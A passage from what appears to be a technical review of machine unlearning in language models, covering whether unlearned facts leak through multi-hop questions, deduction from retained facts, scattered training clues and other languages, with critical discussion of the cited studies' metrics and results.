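Changes in wording mattered much less than the number of hops. Replacing the linking names in two-hop questions with aliases raised accuracy from 27.0% to 29.4%. Prompting the model to work step by step left it at 26.9%. It is a little surprising that step-by-step prompting didn't lower accuracy towards 20%, because a model that writes out its steps eventually has to answer something close to the direct question, "Who wrote *The Shining*?", which it usually got wrong.

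The three-hop results are harder to interpret than the others, partly because the average mixes two question designs. One example asks who wrote the book about the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel, and the answer is Stephen King. Another asks who is married to the author of the book about Jack Torrance, which makes King a step towards the answer, Tabitha King. Shah and colleagues also state that they asked only questions that the original model could answer, but its accuracy at three hops was 84.1%, so they must have included some that it could not. The two-hop figures are better evidence, although the gap there is smaller.

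### Six kinds of indirect question

The questions so far are all chains. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested five other structures as well, borrowed mostly from formal logic. They measured forgetting relative to the original model:

$$FQ = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

Forget quality is one minus the surviving share in the previous table, so 100% means that no correct answers remain and 0% means that accuracy hasn't changed.

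Qian and colleagues illustrate the structures with the toy fact "The apple is red." The table below gives simple example questions for each structure. The last column shows the average forget quality across 18 combinations of six unlearning methods and three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B).

| Structure | Question that depends on "The apple is red" | Average forget quality |
|---|---|---|
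| Direct question | What color is the apple? | 44% |
| Chain (hypothetical syllogism) | What does the apple's color mean at a traffic light? | 43% |
| Rule applied to a case (modus ponens) | If red fruit is ripe, is the apple ripe? | 36% |
| Reasoning back from a negative (modus tollens) | This fruit isn't red. Could it be the apple? | 34% |
| Elimination (disjunctive syllogism) | The apple is red or green, and it isn't green. What color is it? | 39% |
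| Another name (Leibniz's law) | What color is the fruit of *Malus domestica*? | 47% |
| Shared property (conjunctive composition) | What color do the apple and a fire engine have in common? | 53% |

On these averages, forget quality was about the same for chains and direct questions. Individual results varied much more. Forget quality was lower for chains in 10 of the 18 combinations and higher in the other 8, close to the even split expected by chance. Gradient ascent on Llama reached 72.0% on direct questions, 82.8% on chains and 33.3% on elimination. RMU on the same model reached only 22.0% on direct questions but 87.9% on shared properties. Testing only direct questions and chains could therefore miss a method's weakest point, which is Qian and colleagues' main argument.

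Some forget quality scores were negative, meaning the model got more questions right after unlearning than before. Llama scored −54.8% on questions that apply a rule after attention shifting, which trains the model to pay less attention to key words in the forget set. It got about 55% more of these questions right than before unlearning. It can't have learned the answers by being trained to forget them, so the score must also depend on something else, perhaps how the model words its replies or how readily it commits to an answer.

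Questions that rely on elimination or on reasoning back from a negative may contain everything needed to answer them. In one example based on the Harry Potter books, the premises are that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that someone called Entity X won't learn it. A reader who had never heard of Dumbledore could conclude that Entity X isn't his student. A retain-only model would also answer correctly, so a low forget quality on such a question is weak evidence about the unlearning. Three human annotators rated the questions highly for breaking down into the intended steps, but those ratings don't measure whether answering them requires the unlearned fact.

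It is also unclear whether the published table of forget quality covers the MQuAKE questions or the Harry Potter ones. In the accompanying text, one method, PALU, scores 93.0% on MQuAKE with Llama, but its highest value for Llama in the table is 80.6%. The broad finding that structures differ seems safe, but a ranking of the methods based on this table would not be. Qian and colleagues also tried several general ways of recovering unlearned knowledge, and these often recovered more through indirect questions than direct ones.

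*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) is a benchmark built on facts from public knowledge graphs. It filtered out questions that the original model couldn't answer and used only direct questions for unlearning. It scored effectiveness from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more forgetting. On Llama-3-8B, NPO scored 0.635 on direct questions and 0.406 on multi-hop ones, while gradient ascent scored 0.235 and 0.155. With fill-in-the-blank questions, NPO's scores were closer, at 0.573 and 0.491. Like Choi and Shah, *GONE* found less forgetting on multi-hop questions, though the size of the gap evidently depends on the question format.

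A multi-hop leak isn't inevitable on a given set of questions. In the same experiment, NEDS, the method that Dahal and colleagues propose, scored 1.000 for forgetting on both direct and multi-hop questions. NEDS adds a term to NPO that preserves the answers to ten facts closely related to the target. The model's score for keeping unrelated facts fell only from 0.728 to 0.698, so it doesn't seem to have lost its knowledge generally. It is less clear why a term designed to protect neighboring facts would improve forgetting so much. Dahal and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each method, so NEDS may have made stronger unlearning updates.

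*GONE* covers two- and three-hop chains, and Qian's benchmark covers six structures, but people can ask in other ways. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) warns that robustness measured on a fixed list of question types can overstate how far forgetting generalizes. To check for this, the paper uses 736 new questions about TOFU facts, which another model wrote from the original question and answer alone, without seeing the paper's templates.

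### Guesses and shortcuts

A model can answer a multi-hop question correctly without knowing the unlearned fact. For example, Choi and colleagues asked which continent contains the home country of Castres Olympique, a French sports team. The original Llama wrongly placed the team in the United Kingdom but still correctly answered "Europe". After gradient ascent with retain training, the model named France and then Europe, stating both facts, including whichever one it was supposed to have unlearned. A grader who checks only the final answer would treat the two replies as the same.

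One of Qian's questions asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, while the direct question asks for the country. The continent is easier to guess because there are far fewer continents than countries, and a person's name often hints at the right one. If indirect questions tend to have broader answers than direct ones, a model will appear to remember more through the indirect route even after complete erasure.

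Measuring residual access against a retain-only model corrects for this. With $a_o$ for accuracy before unlearning, $a_u$ for accuracy afterwards and $g$ for the retain-only model's accuracy, it is

$$R = \frac{a_u - g}{a_o - g}$$

Estimates of how much knowledge survives unlearning should subtract the score a model could get by guessing. Suppose a model correctly answers 98% of questions about which continent people are from before unlearning and 60% afterwards. If most of the people in the forget set are European, a model that has never heard of them might get 50% by always answering "Europe". Residual access is then 10 points out of 48, or 21%, whereas dividing 60 by 98 without subtracting the guessing score would give 61%.

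None of the three studies reports $g$, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to explain Shah's results. If a model can't guess the direct answers at all, 20% of the knowledge is still accessible through direct questions. Residual access would also be 20% through two-hop questions if a model without the knowledge got 9% of them right, and through three-hop questions if it got 21% right. The 9% rate is low. 21% seems high for questions that ask for a particular author, but it is less far-fetched for a mixed set of questions about very famous people. Guessing could therefore account for a good part of the rise, and perhaps all of it at two hops.

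Results from a retain-only model for TOFU would have easily settled this, but Shah and colleagues reported results only for the original and unlearned models. Where no such model exists, as with MQuAKE's real facts, a tester can still compare questions with similar answers, for example by asking for a country in both the direct and the indirect question.

Shortcuts are a different problem, because the model does have relevant knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) uses a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is supposed to work out the year, 1984, and then the host. But Johansson's name presumably appears near "United States" in many texts, so a model could give that answer without working out the year. A fair test must exclude questions whose subject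 or relation often appears with the answer in training data. It must also check that the model can recall each fact separately and that it answers without writing out the middle step.

Such associations seem to support much of what looks like multi-hop reasoning. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports an analysis in which performance fell by a factor of nearly three when researchers removed the direct shortcuts. It also describes work that traced failures in knowledge editing to neurons linking the first item in a chain directly to the last.

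How a shortcut affects an unlearning test depends on the test's design. In the Tesla question, the unlearned fact is one of the steps. If the training data often mentioned Tesla and Pretoria together, the model could answer "Pretoria" even after unlearning had completely removed the fact that Musk runs the company. The correct answer would then not be evidence of a leak. This is a serious objection to reading Choi's 90.0% as a measure of surviving facts, and it would also explain how Phi could do so much better on multi-hop questions than on direct ones.

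The objection is weaker when the unlearned person is the answer. Jack Torrance and Stephen King must often appear together in text, so a model might connect them directly, without going through *The Shining*. The two-hop question would then be a one-hop question about who created Torrance. But if the developer wanted to remove everything about King, that connection should have gone too, so the model has still leaked. In that case, the unlearning would have missed one fact instead of failing to stop a chain of reasoning. If the developer had asked to remove only (*The Shining*, written by, Stephen King), a retain-only model could keep the link from Torrance to King, and naming King would be legitimate.

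All of these experiments used fairly small models, the largest having 32 billion parameters. Stronger models can usually answer more multi-hop questions before unlearning, which leaves more indirect routes to close, but they may also be better at guessing. In Qian's results, average forget quality was 3 points lower on chains than on direct questions for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 4 points lower for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, but 2 points higher for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Each average covers six methods that differed widely, so these results don't clearly show which effect is larger.

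## Can an unlearned fact be worked out from the facts that remain?

Even after a model has completely lost a fact, the facts that remain can be enough to work it out. For example, Ada Quill's birthplace can be deduced from her twin brother's. In the tests so far, unlearning methods usually leave enough facts for such deductions unless they also destroy a good deal of other knowledge. But most of these tests check whether the remaining facts are sufficient, not whether the model makes the deduction itself.

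*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "deep unlearning" for removing a fact so thoroughly that it no longer follows from the facts the model retains. The paper calls unlearning superficial if it removes only the fact itself. In the paper's example, the target is the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model has also learned that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier. If unlearning removes only the target, anyone who extracts the other two facts can still infer it.

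Some researchers use the term "deep unlearning" more loosely than Wu does. Dahal and colleagues, for instance, apply it to their multi-hop questions, which test what a model answers. Whether a fact is deeply unlearned in Wu's sense depends only on which facts the model has kept.

### Which facts have to go?

Wu and colleagues write each deduction as a rule. The one in the example is

$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

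In words, if X's husband is Z and Y's father is also Z, then Y is X's child. Let $K$ be the set of facts the model knows before unlearning and $R$ the set of rules. The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ contains $K$ and everything that follows from it. To build it, apply every rule to the known facts, add the results, and repeat until nothing new appears. If an unlearning method removes the facts in $U$, it has deeply unlearned the target $k$ when

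$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

A method could satisfy this by deleting everything, so the definition needs a second part. A removal set $U^*$ is minimal if it blocks the deduction and no smaller part of it would:

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U^*, R) \quad\text{and}\quad k \in \Omega(K \setminus V, R)\ \text{ for every } V \subsetneq U^*$$

With only the one rule, Camila's family has two minimal sets, and there is no logical reason to prefer either. Each contains the target and one other fact, either the one about Wyatt's father or the one about Camila's husband.

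Two scores measure how close a method comes to such a set:

$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|} \qquad\qquad \text{Accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus U^*|}$$

Recall is the share of facts in a minimal set that the method has removed, calculated for whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows.

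| Facts removed | Does the target still follow? | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | Yes | 1/2 | 1 |
| Target and Wyatt's father | No | 1 | 1 |
| Target and Camila's husband | No | 1 | 1 |
| All three | No | 1 | 0 |

Removing all three facts blocks the deduction, but one of them could have stayed. Accuracy drops to 0 only because the example has a single fact to keep, and losing one fact among several hundred would barely lower accuracy.

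Recall gives partial credit, but someone can still deduce the target from the remaining facts unless the method has removed at least one whole minimal set. At a recall of 0.8, the method has removed most of the facts it needed to, but the target still follows from the rest.

In a real family, the target fact can be deduced in many more ways. It follows from "Wyatt's mother is Camila" alone, or from who Wyatt's brother is and who that brother's mother is. Some premises can also be deduced from other facts. If a rule turns "Xavier's wife is Camila" into "Camila's husband is Xavier", removing only the second achieves nothing, because it can still be deduced from the first. In Wu's data, deeply unlearning one fact can mean removing more than ten.

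Finding the exact minimal set with the highest recall can be too slow, so Wu and colleagues approximate it. Their algorithm lists every combination of facts that implies the target and removes one random fact from each combination that is still intact. It treats each removed fact as a new target, because that fact may be deducible too. Then it goes through the removed facts one at a time and restores each one that doesn't make the original target deducible again. Repeating this with different random choices produced 6 to 17 different minimal sets for more than half of the facts. The algorithm can still miss the best set, in which case the true recall is a little higher than measured.

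### Forgetting one fact about a fictional family

Wu and colleagues built a dataset called EDU-RELAT about 100 invented people across four generations. It contains 400 family facts and 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs). They also wrote 48 rules for deducing family relationships. They had considered using real facts but found public databases too incomplete. For example, a database might record that country A borders country B but not that B borders A. A later version, Eval-DU, has 862 facts about 100 people, according to *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025).

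The rules leave out surnames, which are also clues. Children in EDU-RELAT take their father's surname, so the name Wyatt Ross already points towards Xavier Ross. Also, two of the ten published rules for "child", read literally, make a son-in-law or daughter-in-law someone's child. This is presumably a misprint, but if the experiments used those rules, some of the minimal sets are wrong.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on all the facts until the models had memorized them. They then unlearned 55 family facts, each in a separate run, using gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and a method called Who's Harry Potter. This last method trains a second model to overfit the target, then lowers the probability of the words that the second model favors. The researchers varied how strongly each method unlearned, for example by changing the number of training steps, and recorded how much other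 knowledge was left once recall reached 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vectors | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

Even in the best result, gradient ascent on Llama 2 removed 23% of the other facts along with the target, and at a recall of 0.8 the target could still be deduced. When unlearning was gentler and kept at least 80% of the other facts, recall on Llama 2 was 0.75 for gradient ascent, 0.70 for NPO and 0.58 for task vectors. On Llama 3, the figures were 0.73, 0.44 and 0.48. Removing only the target was easier, and gradient ascent did it with little loss of other facts.

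The first three methods preserved more on the two larger models. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models represent the connections between facts better, so related facts disappear together. That is possible, but the four models also differ in design and training data, and the pattern isn't consistent. When at least 80% of other facts were kept, task vectors reached a recall of 0.61 on GPT-2 XL but only 0.48 on Llama 3.

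None of these methods used information about which facts imply the target, so any recall beyond the target itself was a side effect. Training a model to forget one family fact damages similar ones, and some of those are premises. Consistent with this, when gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the two Llama models, they retained over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts. Training on facts the model should keep, which the experiment left out, would probably raise accuracy but could lower recall if those facts included the premises.

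Wu and colleagues used their rules to make the deductions and didn't ask the models to make them. Their results therefore apply to a user who collects the remaining facts and reasons from them. A low recall doesn't mean that the model will output the name of Camila's child unprompted.

### When the evidence is only suggestive

The rule about husbands and fathers isn't always true, since Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. A lot of real knowledge also supports a conclusion without proving it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of unlearning who runs a company. The model may still know that a certain person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions, which are clues of varying strength.

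A model can also be more or less sure of each clue. Wei and colleagues turned facts into questions with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and measured the model's uncertainty by the entropy of its answer probabilities, after adjusting them to match how often it was right:

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i$$

The entropy is 0 if all the probability is on one answer and 1 if it is split evenly between two. A fact counted as known if "Yes" was the most likely answer and the entropy was at most 1.

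For each target, they searched YAGO3-10, a public database of over a million facts, for known facts that linked the target's subject to its object in up to three steps. They then gave the linking facts and the model's confidence in each to OpenAI's o4-mini, which rated from 0 to 5 how confidently the target could be inferred from them. The unlearning score is the average relative fall in this rating after unlearning. A score of 1 means that no target has any support left, and 0 means no change.

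They tested five methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 200 targets for each model. In most settings, the score was at least 20% lower when the judge had the related facts than when it had only the target and the model's confidence in it, and in more than half it was over 30% lower. Some of those percentages mean little, however. One method had hardly unlearned anything on Llama, so its small fall from 0.037 to −0.003 counts as a 108% drop.

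The settings where the direct fact was mostly gone are more informative. On Qwen, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other facts scored 0.702 on the targets alone and 0.534 with related facts included. The model still gave the same answers as before to 85% of questions about nearby facts that didn't support the targets. On Llama, one version of plain gradient ascent scored 0.796 on the targets alone and 0.622 with related facts included, but only 26% of the nearby answers were unchanged. So testing the targets alone does seem to overestimate unlearning, by around 0.17 in both cases.

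One target was the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised the model's entropy on it from 0.252 to 1.127, past the cutoff. But the model still retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place, and the judge inferred the target from them. The inference is reasonable but doesn't necessarily follow, because an architecture firm can be known for its work with a property company without having designed every building the company owns.

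The measured leak also depends on how confident the model must be in a fact for it to count as evidence. A stricter cutoff excludes more of the uncertain facts, so the same unlearning scores better. Wei and colleagues conclude that these facts still help an outsider infer the unlearned one, so a test that ignores them will understate the leak.

To check the judge, Wei and colleagues had three PhD students rate the evidence for 50 targets, and the students' ratings correlated strongly with the judge's. Where they disagreed, the students had often missed a path among 50 to 100 facts, or the judge had missed a step. Wei and colleagues also read the judge's explanations for these disagreements and found no use of outside knowledge. But the targets are real facts that o4-mini may have learned in training, and a written explanation doesn't always show what influenced a rating. Wu avoids this problem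 by using fictional families.

### Cutting the paths

A developer who knows which facts support the target can add some of them to the forget set. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes DUMIC, a three-stage method that automates this and works alongside existing unlearning methods.

It first searches for paths from the target's subject to its object by asking the original model for related facts and following the names in the replies. To find names that the replies leave out, it also decodes the model's intermediate layers with a tool called the Jacobian lens. In the second stage, a language model discards paths that connect the two names without supporting the target. The last stage chooses the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining path:

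$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} u(t) \quad \text{such that } C \text{ contains a fact from every path}$$

Here $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$, so facts that it knows well cost more to remove.

Suppose a developer wants a model to unlearn that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. The model can infer this from their having the same father, Arthur, or the same mother, Molly. In this invented example, the model's confidence is 0.95 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.80 that he is Ginny's, 0.90 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.85 that she is Ginny's. DUMIC would remove the two facts about Ginny's parents, whose confidences add up to 1.65, the smallest total that blocks both inferences, and keep the two about Ron's. This is much better than removing all four, but the model still loses who Ginny's parents are when the developer only wanted it to forget that Ron is her brother.

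Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, which are much larger than the models in the earlier studies. They extracted 4,122 facts from the seven Harry Potter books. From the facts each model had learned, they chose the 100 with the most supporting paths as targets. For Qwen, the forget set contained 100 facts with the targets alone, 236 with DUMIC's selection, and 616 with every supporting fact the search found.

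The unlearning score measures how far the model's confidence in the weakest fact on each path has fallen, averaged over paths and then over targets. A path counts as fully broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong. The table shows results for NPO with additional training on retained facts. All values run from 0 to 1. The last column is accuracy on a general reasoning test, on which the original Qwen scored 0.900 and the original Gemma 0.814.

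| Model | Facts unlearned | Unlearning score | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| Qwen | Targets and DUMIC's selection | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |
| Qwen | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |
| Gemma | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| Gemma | Targets and DUMIC's selection | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |
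| Gemma | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |

Unlearning the supporting facts predictably lowers the model's confidence in them, but unlearning only a selection gets much of the benefit with far less damage to nearby answers and reasoning. In the extreme case, plain gradient ascent on Gemma, removing all the supporting facts broke every path but also reduced both the nearby-answer and reasoning scores to zero. With DUMIC's selection, the unlearning score was 0.690, nearby answers were 90.5% unchanged and the reasoning score was 0.698.

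Some of the improvement comes from training on more examples. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only forget set to 236 examples, the same size as DUMIC's, Qwen's score with gradient ascent rose from 0.799 to 0.871. DUMIC's selection reached 0.926, so more than half of its apparent gain came without choosing supporting facts. Across the five unlearning methods, that share ranged from a third to three quarters. With every method, DUMIC still scored higher, by 0.033 to 0.167, but it also changed more of the nearby answers.

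Averaging over paths makes the results look safer than they are, because one intact path is enough to recover a fact. Qwen's targets had about 32 supporting paths each in the full set of facts from the books, so a score of 0.926 out of 1 is equivalent to leaving two complete paths per target. Wang's definition of deep unlearning requires every path to be weak, and we can't tell from the average score how many targets meet it.

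The search misses paths as well. For Qwen, it found 2,618 paths after filtering, compared with 3,197 from the facts in the books. For Gemma, it found 1,376, compared with 2,794, and would have found 828 without the Jacobian lens. The method also can't cut a deduction that doesn't form a path from subject to object, such as ruling out every alternative.

Forgetting became harder as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score across methods fell from 0.991 for the 50 targets with the most paths to 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. Wang and colleagues think the search may have found a smaller share of the paths for the additional targets. Real removal requests can cover thousands of facts, so the decline matters more than the good result for 50.

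### Clues scattered through the training data

The supporting facts so far have been few enough to list, but a model may also infer something from thousands of small clues, none of which reveals much by itself. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studied whether a model can learn a fact that is missing from its training data when indirect evidence for it remains.

In their best-known experiment, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements that gave the distance or direction between a known city and a place with a name like "City 50337", for example 16,900 km to Sydney. No statement revealed that City 50337 was Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't just pick a near neighbor, and the researchers added noise so that the distances wouldn't match figures it had memorized. One distance is consistent with a circle of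 places, but accurate distances to three suitable cities are generally enough to fix a point on the globe.

When asked directly, the fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs and five cities. They could also use what they had inferred. Asked to choose a typical food of the unnamed city, with the other options taken from neighboring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%. They did this without any training statements in the prompt and without writing out their reasoning. An ordinary GPT-3.5 given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt essentially failed on this task, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had inferred the cities during training rather than when asked.

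This complicates using a retain-only model as the standard for ignorance, because the model could have inferred a missing fact during training and stored it in its weights. It would then answer a direct question correctly without visible reasoning. Removing a few premises probably wouldn't prevent this, because each city had about 5,000 training examples and no small group of them was essential.

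The inference in this experiment was fairly easy, though. The five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) are all very well known, and the fine-tuning data contained only relevant clues, whereas real training data would bury them among unrelated text. The experiment also added clues to a model rather than unlearning anything, so it doesn't show how often an unlearned model would work out a fact from the evidence left in its weights.

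Results on the other four tasks were mixed. In one, models were trained on individual coin flips. Models trained on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time gave that figure a higher probability than models trained on a 70% coin, and the difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined many examples. However, the models' absolute accuracy was low. In another task, models saw inputs and outputs of unnamed arithmetic functions. They could write down most of the simple functions, such as $x + 14$, but struggled with those that combined multiplication and addition. They did worst when each example came from one of two functions and nothing in the data indicated which. Their answers in that case were poor, though better than chance.

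Treutlein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that matter for safety, which would be much more complex. That conclusion may be out of date, because GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and current models are far more capable than either. Models that can write out long reasoning have additional ways to rebuild removed knowledge, including algorithms.

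Later work found that a newer model had this ability only in some cases. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, without any examples of their replies. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that start with vowels. The researchers then showed the model a conversation in which it seemed to have behaved like one of the chatbots, and asked for its name. GPT-4o often recognized itself as Pangolin but mostly failed with the other two, and it was less likely to say Axolotl after seeing replies full of vowels. The smaller GPT-4o mini struggled with all three.

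The descriptions can affect a model even when it fails to name the chatbot. In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained models in stages on replies in which more and more words started with vowels. A GPT-4o model that had already learned the description of Axolotl took up the habit more strongly than one that hadn't. A connection can therefore influence what a model does even if a direct question doesn't reveal it.

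## Does forgetting in one language carry over to other languages?

Forgetting in one language usually carries over to others, but only partly and very unevenly. In the largest study so far, two of three unlearning methods removed nearly all of the target knowledge in the language used for unlearning but, on average, only 64% and 82% of it in other languages. Smaller studies found anything from almost no carryover to almost complete carryover. Much of that disagreement comes from how researchers taught the facts, how strongly they applied the unlearning and how they scored the answers.

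Research on knowledge editing had already shown that edits made in Chinese or English transferred poorly to the other language. In *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Choi, Min and Choo (2024) reported that existing unlearning methods didn't transfer between languages either. In *Learn and Unlearn*, Lu and Koehn (2024) trained models on fake news in one language at a time and found that it spread to other languages, where standard unlearning was ineffective.

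These experiments can vary the language in which the model learned a fact, the language the developer used for unlearning, the language of the question and the language of the answer. Suppose a model learned from English text that the novelist Ada Quill was born in Valparaíso, and a developer then used English questions to make the model unlearn this. Someone might then ask in Turkish where Quill was born. Requesting the answer in English can recover the birthplace even when requesting it in Turkish does not.

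Translating a question doesn't give the model any new premises to reason from, so a correct answer is less likely to have been re-derived than it is with multi-step questions.

### Unlearning in one language and testing in 173 others

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested 174 language–script pairs, counting each script of a language separately. They trained three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) on facts about TOFU's fictional authors in one of 27 languages at a time, then made them unlearn a tenth of the authors in that same language. They used three unlearning methods: RMU, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) and GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. This produced 243 unlearned models, and another 44 that had been trained on the facts in three languages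 each brought the total to 287.

Each model had a matching retain-only model, which was never trained on the material to be forgotten, so Skow and colleagues could use it as a baseline for measuring residual access. They calculated $R$ with the formula given earlier for multi-step questions, using the average probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. Removal is $1 - R$.

Suppose a model gives the correct Turkish answers about Quill a probability of 0.30 before unlearning and 0.17 afterwards, while the retain-only model gives them 0.10. Residual access is then 0.07 out of 0.20, or 35%, and removal is 65%. Because the model had gained only 0.20 in Turkish to begin with, a final probability that looks low can still include a substantial share of that gain. If unlearning had pushed the probability down to 0.08, removal would be 110%. The model would then give the correct answers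 a lower probability than a model never trained on Quill, which may itself be a sign that something was removed.

The table shows averages over the models taught in one language. The first three columns of figures give removal.

| Method | Question and answer in the unlearning language | Only the question in another language | Both in another language | Access left in the worst language | Other languages at least 90% cleared |
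|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 75.4% | 18.0% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 26.2% | 71.1% |
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 49.2% | 30.0% |

In the unlearning language, RMU matched the retain-only model almost exactly, so a developer who tested only that language would miss the knowledge that remained in others. RMU cleared the knowledge from fewer than one in five of the other languages, and in the worst one three quarters of it was still accessible. GradDiff's average of 110.5% is also misleading, because languages it pushed below the retain-only model offset those where it removed too little. It left 29% of the other languages less than 90% cleared.

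The models had often learned little in other languages that unlearning could remove. Teaching a model the facts raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in the language of teaching, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both the question and the answer were. By Skow's threshold, the models had acquired meaningful access in about half of the other languages, and Llama in fewer than a third. Since $R$ divides by the amount gained, it is noisy where the gain is small.

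Most of the languages that kept the most knowledge have little training text, but some of the best-resourced ones also kept a lot, and the pattern changed with the method. Tests therefore need to include both major languages and ones with little training text. Languages that gained more from the teaching also tended to lose more during unlearning, partly because the starting probability is used to calculate both the gain and the loss. Even after a large loss, a lot of knowledge can remain.

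Machine translation limits how far these results can be trusted for the rarer languages. Skow and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to translate the questions and checked the result by translating it back into English. In 19 languages, more than half of the question-answer pairs failed that check, although the back-translation system may have caused some of the failures. The models were also small, and Llama scored close to chance on a reading test in several low-resource languages.

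### Learning in one language and unlearning in another

In Skow's main experiment, the developer unlearns the facts in the language the model learned them in. Xiang and colleagues varied the learning and unlearning languages separately. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on all 200 authors in one language. They then used DPO to make it unlearn two of them in each of the five languages in turn. To check whether each written answer matched the correct one, they used a second model trained to recognize whether one sentence implies another.

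The table gives scores out of 100 for questions in the language the model was taught in, followed by the change after unlearning in each language. Each change is an average over five choices of authors to forget.

| Taught and asked in | Before | Unlearned in English | in Chinese | in German | in Russian | in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
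| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning removed nearly all knowledge of the facts when it was done in the language they were taught in. When it was done in another language, the effect ranged from no loss to a loss of more than half. Unlearning in English removed 55 of the 99 points for facts learned in Turkish and 41 of the 90 for facts learned in German, but had no effect on facts learned in Chinese.

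The Turkish result is surprising because the Turkish-taught model scored only 11 on English questions, yet it lost most of its knowledge in Turkish after unlearning in English. Xiang and colleagues think that the model did retrieve the knowledge when asked in English and just couldn't express the answer in English. To test this, they told models that hadn't yet unlearned anything to answer in the language they were taught in, whatever the language of the question. This raised the English-taught model's score on German questions from 11 to 72, and its scores on Chinese, Russian and Turkish questions by 27 to 30 points. Unlearning also tended to transfer better between pairs of languages with larger gains (a correlation of 0.50), and an analysis of the model's layers supported the same explanation.

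Low scores in other languages after unlearning are easy to misread without the scores from before. The English-taught model scored 93 in English before unlearning but only 10 to 15 in the other four languages. After unlearning in English, it scored 4 to 10 in those languages. A tester who saw only the final scores might think that forgetting had spread very well. The same model could have answered many more of those questions correctly in English, so testing only with questions and answers in the same language would also have understated what it knew.

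Xiang and colleagues attribute the pattern to language families and scripts. English shares both with German, only the family with Russian, only the script with Turkish, and neither with Chinese. Consistent with this, unlearning in English affected facts learned in German and Turkish far more than those learned in Chinese. Other comparisons are weaker evidence because their margins of error were large. The English-taught model's score fell by 16 points (±13) after unlearning in Turkish and by 7 points (±9) after unlearning in Chinese. Unlearning in English lowered the German-taught model's score by 41 points, whereas unlearning in German lowered the English-taught model's score by 17. Unlearning in English may have carried over more because models are usually trained on much more English text.

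### Why the studies disagree

Other researchers taught their models the same facts in every language, which is closer to the case of a famous person whose biography appears in many languages. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught Aya-Expanse 8B the TOFU authors in ten languages, then unlearned two of those authors in one language at a time. They concluded that forgetting mostly stays in the language used for unlearning.

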